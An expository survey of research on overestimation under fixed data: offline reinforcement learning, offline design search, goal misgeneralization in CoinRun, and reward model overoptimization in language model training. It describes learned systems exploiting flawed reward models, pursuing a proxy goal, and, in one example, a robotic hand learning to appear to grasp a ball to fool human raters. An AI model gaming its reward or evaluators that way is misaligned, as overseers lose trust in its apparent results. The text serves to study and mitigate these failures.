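Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each record consists of a situation *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. The method moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the target

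*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next actions *a*′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A reinforcement learning agent normally collects new data as it learns, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, because experiments would be costly or dangerous. The action with the highest estimated value may then be one that nobody tried. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. The network gives an unrealistic value to an action missing from the data, and the update uses that value to compute its estimates for actions that are in the data.

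Suppose a walking robot is always in the same situation and has two actions, a step and a leap. Every record shows a step, which earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping forever is worth 10. A leap would make the robot fall and earn nothing. Suppose the network, extrapolating from small differences between steps, always estimates the value of a leap as 1.2 times that of a step. If each update replaces the value of a step with its target, the estimates change as follows.

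| Updates | Step | Leap | Step, if the maximum ignores leaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 574 | 689 | 9.9 |

Every reward in the data is 1, yet the agent comes to value a fall at nearly 700. Each update multiplies the old value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 before adding the reward, so the estimates keep growing. If the network valued a leap at only 1.1 times the value of a step, the value of a step would settle at 100, still ten times the correct value.

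An agent that could act would try the leap, fall over and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction because it can't try the leap. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help an agent that can act, because they lead it to explore.

### Standard agents on fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard method at the time, on three sets of a million steps:

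- the whole training history of another DDPG agent, with a lot of random noise in its actions
- the records that another DDPG agent was producing and learning from at the same time
- the behaviour of an agent that had finished training

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that produced the data. The second result is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records. But only one agent chose the actions, so only its mistakes were corrected by the records. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon came to prefer actions that the expert didn't take. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

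Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), takes the maximum only over actions like those in the data. In the walking example, this removes the leap, as the last column of the table shows. Because a real robot is almost never in exactly the same situation twice, BCQ trains a second network to suggest actions similar to the recorded ones. It samples several suggestions, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to imitation with one suggestion and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited suggestions and adjustments.

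Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a world with finitely many situations and no randomness, the batch-constrained method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. This policy is at least as good as the one that gathered the data if the agent starts from a recorded situation. It can be better because it can join the start of one recorded path to the end of another.

In the simulated robot tasks, BCQ always matched or beat the policy that gathered the data. Plain imitation did better than BCQ when all the data came from an expert. But when the expert acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, BCQ did much better than the policy it learned from.

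How badly standard methods fail depends on how varied the data are. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recorded 10 million steps of Atari games from a single, partly trained agent. Many offline methods did worse than that agent. A version of BCQ did best, but it mostly matched what the agent could do without its random moves. They contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which standard methods trained offline on 50 million steps from an agent's entire training history did about as well as an agent that could play the games while learning. A training history records what happened under many policies, including bad ones, so methods have to guess the outcomes of fewer actions.

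### Lowering the value of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but lowers the values of actions that the learned policy takes more often than the data do. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the network to minimize

α × (average *Q* of the policy's actions − average *Q* of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error of the usual update),

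where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the estimates are stored in a table with a separate entry for each action, the minimum is at

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = usual target − α(π(*a*)/β(*a*) − 1),

where π is the learned policy and β is the policy that gathered the data. Suppose one action makes up 20% of the data but 90% of the learned policy's choices. Its value falls by 3.5α. The other action makes up 80% of the data and 10% of the policy's choices, so its value *rises* by 0.875α. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value falls by about 3.1α.

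Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimates for individual recorded actions may still be too high. The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. For an action that never appears, like the leap, β is zero and the penalty in the formula is infinite. In a neural network, where all the estimates share the same weights, the effect is less extreme and harder to predict.

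In experiments, conservative Q-learning (CQL) often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods, especially on data that mixed several kinds of behaviour. On several datasets recorded from people, it was the only method that beat plain imitation.

Other methods learn a world model and plan inside it. They subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain, such as where separately trained copies of it disagree. Suppose the copies predict an average reward of 5 for an unusual move, with a spread of 2, and an average of 3 for a familiar move, with a spread of 0.1. If the penalty is twice the spread, the unusual move scores 1 and the familiar move 2.8. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) cite two methods from that year that used pessimistic world models successfully.

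These remedies differ in how they treat an action that is good but untried. BCQ takes it only if the network that suggests actions generates a similar one. CQL takes it if the action's estimated advantage is larger than the penalty. A planner with a world model can also find new sequences of familiar actions, and its penalty applies to unfamiliar situations as well as unfamiliar actions. But this penalty works only if the copies' predictions differ where they are wrong.

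### What the data have to cover

Pessimism has a useful mathematical property, which is easiest to see when an agent makes only one decision. Suppose the agent's estimate for each action *a* is within a known margin Γ(*a*) of the truth. A pessimistic agent subtracts the margin from each estimate and picks the action with the highest result. If we compare its pick with any other action *a*, then

true value of the pick ≥ low estimate of the pick ≥ low estimate of *a* ≥ true value of *a* − 2Γ(*a*).

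The pick can therefore be worse than *a* by at most twice the margin for *a*, whatever the margins of the other actions. If the data cover one good action well, the agent will do nearly as well as that action, even if a thousand bad actions have hardly any data.

For example, suppose the margin is 1/√*n* after *n* trials. An action with an average reward of 0.60 over 1,000 trials has a low estimate of about 0.57, and one that averaged 0.90 over four trials has a low estimate of 0.40. The pessimistic agent picks the first action, while an agent that maximizes average reward picks the second, whose high average may just be luck.

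Jin and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at every step. (Agents that can explore often add a bonus of the same form instead, which encourages them to try uncertain actions.) With the penalty, the loss depends only on how well the data cover the path that the best policy would follow. They also proved that, when rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, no method can do much better in the worst case.

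In principle, an agent could therefore learn careful driving from records of careful drivers, without any crashes in the data. But the margins must be valid for every option, including those with no data. As in the poisoned burrito example, this requires a description that includes the dangerous difference. Jin and colleagues show how to build valid margins for linear worlds, but nobody has a general way to check them for a large neural network.

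If the data contain no good policy, the margin along the best path covers the whole range of possible rewards, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this part of the loss. An agent that has seen only reckless drivers may learn to copy the least reckless of them, but it has no evidence about how to drive carefully.

Pessimism can also reduce reward when the data are good, if the penalties are larger than necessary. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit this loss by using several recorded rewards in a row before relying on an estimate. If the estimate of future reward is 10 too low and γ = 0.9, an update that uses one recorded reward passes on 9 of that error, while one that uses three passes on about 7.3. The recorded steps also pull the estimates towards the value of the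 policy that took them, which acts as a mild restraint. The method consistently beat one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and is guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy that gathered the data.

### Searching for better designs

Design searches have the same problem, though they don't involve a sequence of decisions. The simplest method, called gradient ascent, trains a network to predict a design's score, then changes a design in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the predicted score. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues compared this method with others on seven tasks in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021).

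| Design | Best in the data | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| Body of a D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Controller for the Hopper robot | 1.000 | 1.035 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| DNA sequence of 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.695 |

The search produced an ant body about half as good as one already in the data, although the network must have predicted an improvement. But the search beat the best recorded design on five of the seven tasks, so overestimates don't ruin every search.

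Two features of the test may have made the searches look better than they were. First, each method proposed 128 designs and received the score of the best one, which is reasonable if testing 128 designs is cheap and safe. Second, the "true" scores for the superconductors, the proteins and the longer DNA sequences came from another learned model. A design that scored well because of errors in the first model might also score well because of some of the same errors in the second, so these results don't establish that a real protein would glow more brightly.

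Trabucco and colleagues' method, conservative objective models (COMs), adapts the CQL penalty to designs. During training, it repeatedly takes a recorded design, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current predictions, and lowers the prediction for the design it reaches. It also raises the predictions for recorded designs so that the penalty does not lower predictions everywhere. For the cook whose learned score kept rising with the amount of salt, COMs would follow the score to a very salty soup, lower that soup's predicted score without anyone having to taste it, and repeat until extra salt no longer raised the score.

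Under several assumptions, and with a strong enough penalty, the designs this search finds have predicted scores that are on average no higher than their true scores. The final search also takes 50 steps, to stay in the region where training has lowered the predictions. A longer or more exploratory search could leave that region.

COMs were the only method that beat the best recorded design on all seven tasks. Their average rescaled score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the runner-up, which followed the average prediction of several networks. The advantage came mainly from the robot tasks. On the Hopper controller, COMs scored about 1.3 times as much as the best earlier method. On the other tasks the differences were small, and on the short DNA sequences COMs scored 0.945, slightly below plain gradient ascent. Trabucco and colleagues also found that COMs came within one standard deviation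 of the top score on four tasks, but so did an older method with a much lower average.

For the ant's body, the result depended heavily on the kind of pessimism. Taking the lowest prediction from a group of networks raised the score from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the 0.565 of the best recorded design. A search by random variation averaged 1.214, more than twice the best recorded score, but with a standard deviation of 0.732 over eight runs. Some bodies unlike those in the data were evidently much better than the recorded ones, but a user who could build only one robot would have had no reliable way to find them.

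That user would also have to choose the penalty's strength. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that the strength is hard to tune without testing new designs. They used one setting for all tasks with continuous measurements and another for proteins and DNA, and found that results were not very sensitive to the choice.

### The coin and the wall

An agent with unlimited practice may still learn the wrong goal if its training never separates that goal from the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

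The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" fit the training levels equally well, and the agent had learned something closer to the second. It kept its skills in the new levels, where it still dodged the enemies and cleared the gaps. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill because a capable agent can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal. They also found it in mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

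More varied training largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed far fewer coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, to make more use of rare examples. In a maze game this raised the share of levels that separated the two goals, and in some cases it prevented the mistake. All of these remedies need at least a few levels with the coin somewhere else, so somebody has to think of moving it or leave its position to chance.

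### Asking for help in CoinRun

Even if nobody thought of moving the coin during training, the agent might notice that something was unusual and ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 levels with moved coins. The mentor was a second agent that had trained on such levels, and it chose the first agent's next action whenever the first agent asked.

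Five of the rules Trinh and colleagues tried made the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do. All five improved its score, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. They then tried Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs, on both the picture of the game and the agent's internal features. This worked better than the uncertainty rules. But asking at random moments worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five uncertainty rules, probably because it often brought in the mentor before the agent had gone wrong.

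To find out how much better a rule could do, they trained two askers on the levels with moved coins, which no real system could do in advance. Both did far better than the detectors. The asker given the picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The asker given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps, against 13.4% when it was absent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

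Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, since training had never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, where it sat. A detector that reads those features can't detect that the coin has moved, just as the image classifier's features could not separate dogs from cats. The conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Langosco and colleagues' agent collected moved coins more often than it would have collected invisible ones.

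Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarizes a follow-up in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two rules for when to ask did best. One was to ask when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. The other was to ask with the same small probability at every step, which works like a loose time limit. With a 1% chance per step, an agent that finishes in 30 steps has a 26% chance of asking, while one that is still going after 300 steps has a 95% chance of having asked. Deep SVDD and a method based on disagreement between several networks did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the mentor.

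The rule based on the agent's confidence did much better here than similar rules had in 2024. The change in the mentor's role may explain this, since a mentor who takes over at the wall can go back for the coin. Even the best rules had only moderate success. Average scores ranged from about 8 out of 10 without help to about 9.5 with the mentor in charge throughout. The score without help was this high because the agent often hits the coin by accident.

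Detectors have done better on some simulated robots. *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026) describes a planner that produces actions by running an optimization and uses the optimization's behaviour to detect unfamiliar tasks. It rated an unfamiliar task as stranger than a familiar one 93% of the time, against 53% for the baseline. The best version caught 84% of unfamiliar cases while passing 90% of familiar ones, and early warnings saved 44% of the time the robot would have spent on unfamiliar tasks. But the unfamiliar tasks came from a different set, which is probably a much more obvious change than a coin in a new place.

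*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats erratic behaviour and lack of progress as separate failures, each with its own detector. An agent running confidently towards the wrong wall isn't erratic, so only the lack-of-progress detector would have much chance of catching it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing rules about when an agent should hand control to an expert, across several simulated environments. As in CoinRun, the agent has no contact with the expert during training.

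Asking for help only after progress stops works in CoinRun because the agent comes to no harm by reaching the wall. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, which would make asking at the wall too late. The experiments also gave the agent a mentor who answered at once and knew what to do, and they counted requests for help without penalizing the agent for them. A doctor supervising many surgical robots might respond slowly, or might be as unfamiliar with the situation as the robot asking for help.

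## Experiments that optimize language models against a learned reward

People can compare only a small share of a language model's possible answers, so developers train a second network to predict people's choices, then search for answers that this network scores highly. This search has the same weakness as searches for robot bodies or proteins, but here researchers have measured how the true quality of the results changes as the search gets stronger.

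### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for answer *y* to prompt *x*. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))).

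A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Developers use the scores in two ways. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more common, usually with a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximize

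average reward − λ × KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both methods shift the answers away from those that people judged. Suppose we rank a model's possible answers to a prompt by reward score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank *u*, but the rank of the best of *n* answers has density *nu*^(*n*−1). With *n* = 16, half of the returned answers rank in the top 4%. With *n* = 1,000, half rank in the top 0.07%. If people had compared 100,000 pairs of ordinary answers, only about 140 of those 200,000 answers would be in that top 0.07%.

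The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the original model is the average of ln(*nu*^(*n*−1)) over the returned answers, which comes to

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. The formula is an upper limit because a real model sometimes gives the same answer twice. Best-of-*n* also makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before. A quantilizer guarantees the same kind of limit, but reinforcement learning does not.

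Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models trained on the same comparisons often choose different answers. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five versions of a language model that differed only in the random seed of their original training. On new comparisons from the same source, the 25 were almost equally accurate (69.3% for one size on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points). Yet two reward models built on different versions disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning.

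### A large model in place of people

Measuring true quality at every stage of a search would take far too many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a language model against each proxy.

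The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. By these formulas, best-of-*n* loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence where the gain peaked, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for models very close to the original, because its slope is infinite at zero KL divergence.

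Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly with them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the safe limit on KL divergence differs between the two methods.

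Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen optimized models write far too much in other experiments, but they did not test this explanation directly. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, stronger optimization would leave the gold score below the proxy score, as Smith and Winkler described, but would not reduce it.

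A gold model makes thousands of measurements practical and shows exactly when the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold model's, but it can't show whether people would agree with those scores. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose what only looks right, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball, and no experiment with a gold model includes that error. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share mistakes, in which case the experiment understates the problem. On the other hand, the gold model is itself a learned network, so some of the fall in its scores could come from underrating strange answers that people would have liked.

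### What later measurements added

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the pattern with open models instead of OpenAI's. They also found it after reversing a quarter of the gold judge's choices to imitate disagreement among people. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the pattern is familiar in practice too. A training run looks healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

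Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters to study the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 experiments had not pinned down. In their theory, the values of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the largest possible gain then grows roughly as

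√min(ln *M*, *K*).

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gains were close to linear in √ln *M*. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in ln *M* did about equally well. The formula implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand to a million would justify doubling the budget.

The theory gives an upper limit on how much a policy can gain, but does not explain why a policy that exceeds its budget gets worse. Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-*n* and a related method that reweights answers already drawn, but not yet with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

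### Close to which data?

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) gives the usual argument for a KL penalty. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers from the reference policy, so a policy that stays near the reference gives answers of the kind the reward model was well trained on.

But the answers compared to train the reward model often come from a source other than the reference policy. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tasks, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote them, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A policy can then have zero KL divergence from its reference and still produce answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes measuring distance from the reward model's training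 data instead. It models which next words occur in those data, and treats an answer as unsupported if it contains a word that the data would not produce at that point. This resembles the restriction to recorded actions in offline reinforcement learning.

In the 2022 experiments, where the compared answers did come from the policy, the penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization with a penalty alone, but only at a strength of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

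*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't repair it. The paper adds that some recent large training runs succeeded without a penalty. But at least one of those runs used fixed rules to score its answers, so its success is weak evidence about learned rewards.

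### Asking several reward models

If separately trained reward models disagree about unfamiliar answers, their disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores in three ways. The invented scores below show how the three methods differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
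| Ordinary | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Strange | 6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The mean favours the strange answer because of one inflated score, while the two pessimistic rules favour the ordinary one.

With best-of-*n*, the pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization up to *n* = 12,500. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, using the plain mean of the ensemble's rewards led to overoptimization. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the strength needed without an ensemble, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance.

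Eisenstein and colleagues, who used comparisons made by people, got less encouraging results. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members differed in their original training, but some failures remained because every member made the same mistake. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became too short, those optimized for general quality became too long, and an assistant optimized for helpfulness overused stock formats.

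*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, it converges to the policy that its members' average reward would produce, including any bias they share. For example, if each member has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and all of them overrate long answers by 0.5, averaging a hundred members reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.1 but leaves the shared bias at 0.5. Coste and colleagues' results may be more favourable partly because their gold judge was a single network, whose preferences could be easier to learn than those of many people.

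### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add pessimism to best-of-*n* with just one reward model. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal features, using typical answers to practice questions. The predictor learns to do this well for answers like those and tends to do badly for others, so its error works as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then returns the answer with the highest value of

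*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ‖*P*(*x*, *y*) − *T*(*x*, *y*)‖²,

where *T* stands for the reward model's features and *P* for the predictor's attempt at them.

They tested this on questions with known answers, so the results do not depend on a gold judge. A small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each question. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and most of BigBench-Hard is not mathematical.

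| Correct answers with 512 candidates | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell with more candidates. The penalty mostly prevented this drop. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it returned the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model.

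Part of the improvement may come from favouring correctly formatted answers rather than from caution. The instructions required a particular format for the final answer, which typical answers follow, and Yu and colleagues describe the penalty as favouring answers in the right format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor was trained to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Predictors that reproduced the reward model's features too accurately also did slightly worse, because they were accurate on strange answers as well.

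Yu and colleagues argue that keeping the whole distribution of answers close to the original model's is too conservative because it penalizes good departures as much as bad ones. They instead penalize each answer separately, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the policy so that β ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) predicts people's choices as a reward would. Here β sets how closely the policy must keep to its reference. Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

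Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, explain this by what the data have to cover. For a policy π and data from a source π_data, they measure coverage of a prompt by

*C* = Σ π(*a*)²/π_data(*a*),

summed over possible answers *a*. If a good policy always gives an answer that makes up 20% of the data, *C* is 5. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer, *C* is a million. The guarantees for DPO depend on the largest *C* of any policy, because DPO might be drawn to any answer whose value it has overestimated. A pessimistic method needs a small *C* only for one good policy, as in offline reinforcement learning.

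Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into a few parts and trains a policy on each. It then gives every answer the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns, after an adjustment for scale, and rescales the results to add up to one. The construction resembles the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed, except that the leftover probability goes to other answers instead of a request for help. (Barla and colleagues suggest that a future version could say "I do not know" when the policies agree on too little.)

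In tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the original model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With two or three policies, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. At its best, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on a Llama model, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier remedies. Using more policies sometimes made the results worse, because each policy had less training data. The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers. Its error bound grows with the square root of the number of prompts and in proportion to the number of possible answers, so it gives no useful guarantee for real language.

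### When staying close gets in the way

These remedies all keep the policy near something familiar, which also limits how much it can improve. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can fail even when the reward is exactly right. The paper measures a model's coverage by how many answers one must draw, on average, to get an optimal answer.

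Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, one time in six, a good answer worth 0.9 half the time, and one of many bad answers worth 0 the rest of the time. A small step of the simplest reinforcement learning method raises the average reward but lowers the chance of the best answer, because the good answer is more common and gains faster. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case where this chance falls much further. At first, the model takes at most six draws on average to produce the best answer. Before it comes within ε of the best possible reward, it passes through a stage where the number of draws is exponential in 1/√ε. If the constants were 1, that would be about 22,000 draws for ε = 0.01. The average reward rises throughout, but learning almost stops at this stage because it depends on the best answer, which the model hardly ever produces.

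A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the best reward, but a weak penalty has little effect until the damage is done. A strong penalty protects the rare best answers but keeps the model near its starting point. They propose using a strong penalty and repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest version of the model. They prove that, if the training between resets is accurate enough, the model reaches the best reward and, for most prompts, its probability of giving an optimal answer never falls below half its starting value.

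Resets allow the model to end up any distance from where it began, which a conservative designer wanted to avoid. The theorem assumes that the reward is the real goal, so it gives no protection against a flawed reward. Some evidence suggests that resets also help with learned rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference worked better than gradually weakening the penalty in summarization experiments. It suggests this is because each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has been reliable so far.

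### Mistakes about familiar answers

The stock formats that Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant overused are ordinary text, so keeping a policy close to the reference policy does little to prevent them. If the reference policy uses such a format 10% of the time, another policy can use it every time while diverging from the reference by only 2.3 nats. A detector of unfamiliar answers would not flag any of these answers. RLHF Book calls overoptimization a problem of measurement and not of generalization, and gives verbose, confident answers as an example. This seems too strong as a general claim, because penalizing unfamiliar answers helped so much on the mathematics problems, but it fits the cases where all the reward models overrate the same ordinary habit.

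Correcting one such habit by hand may not be enough. In the 2024 experiments with DPO, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

New comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about both familiar and unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of stopping *k* times during reinforcement learning to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*, so ten rounds would add about 2.3β*d*. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

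Fresh judgements are expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model without them in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal features as input, and they retrain a small part of it as the policy changes. This raised the policy's win rate on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the new training pairs consist of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, so if it already overrates long answers, the new pairs will repeat the mistake.

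## Tests of language models outside their training data

Language models' apparent ability to handle almost any request doesn't by itself show that they generalize, because a question that looks new may be answered somewhere in their training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders usually can't check. Some researchers therefore invent small tasks, train models on some of the cases and test them on the rest.

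### Reasoning about shifted letters

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to reason about strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order to ABCD gives NOPQ and then OPQN. The models had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

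On the pairs of operations used in training, the models were right every time. On new pairs they failed in revealing ways.

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
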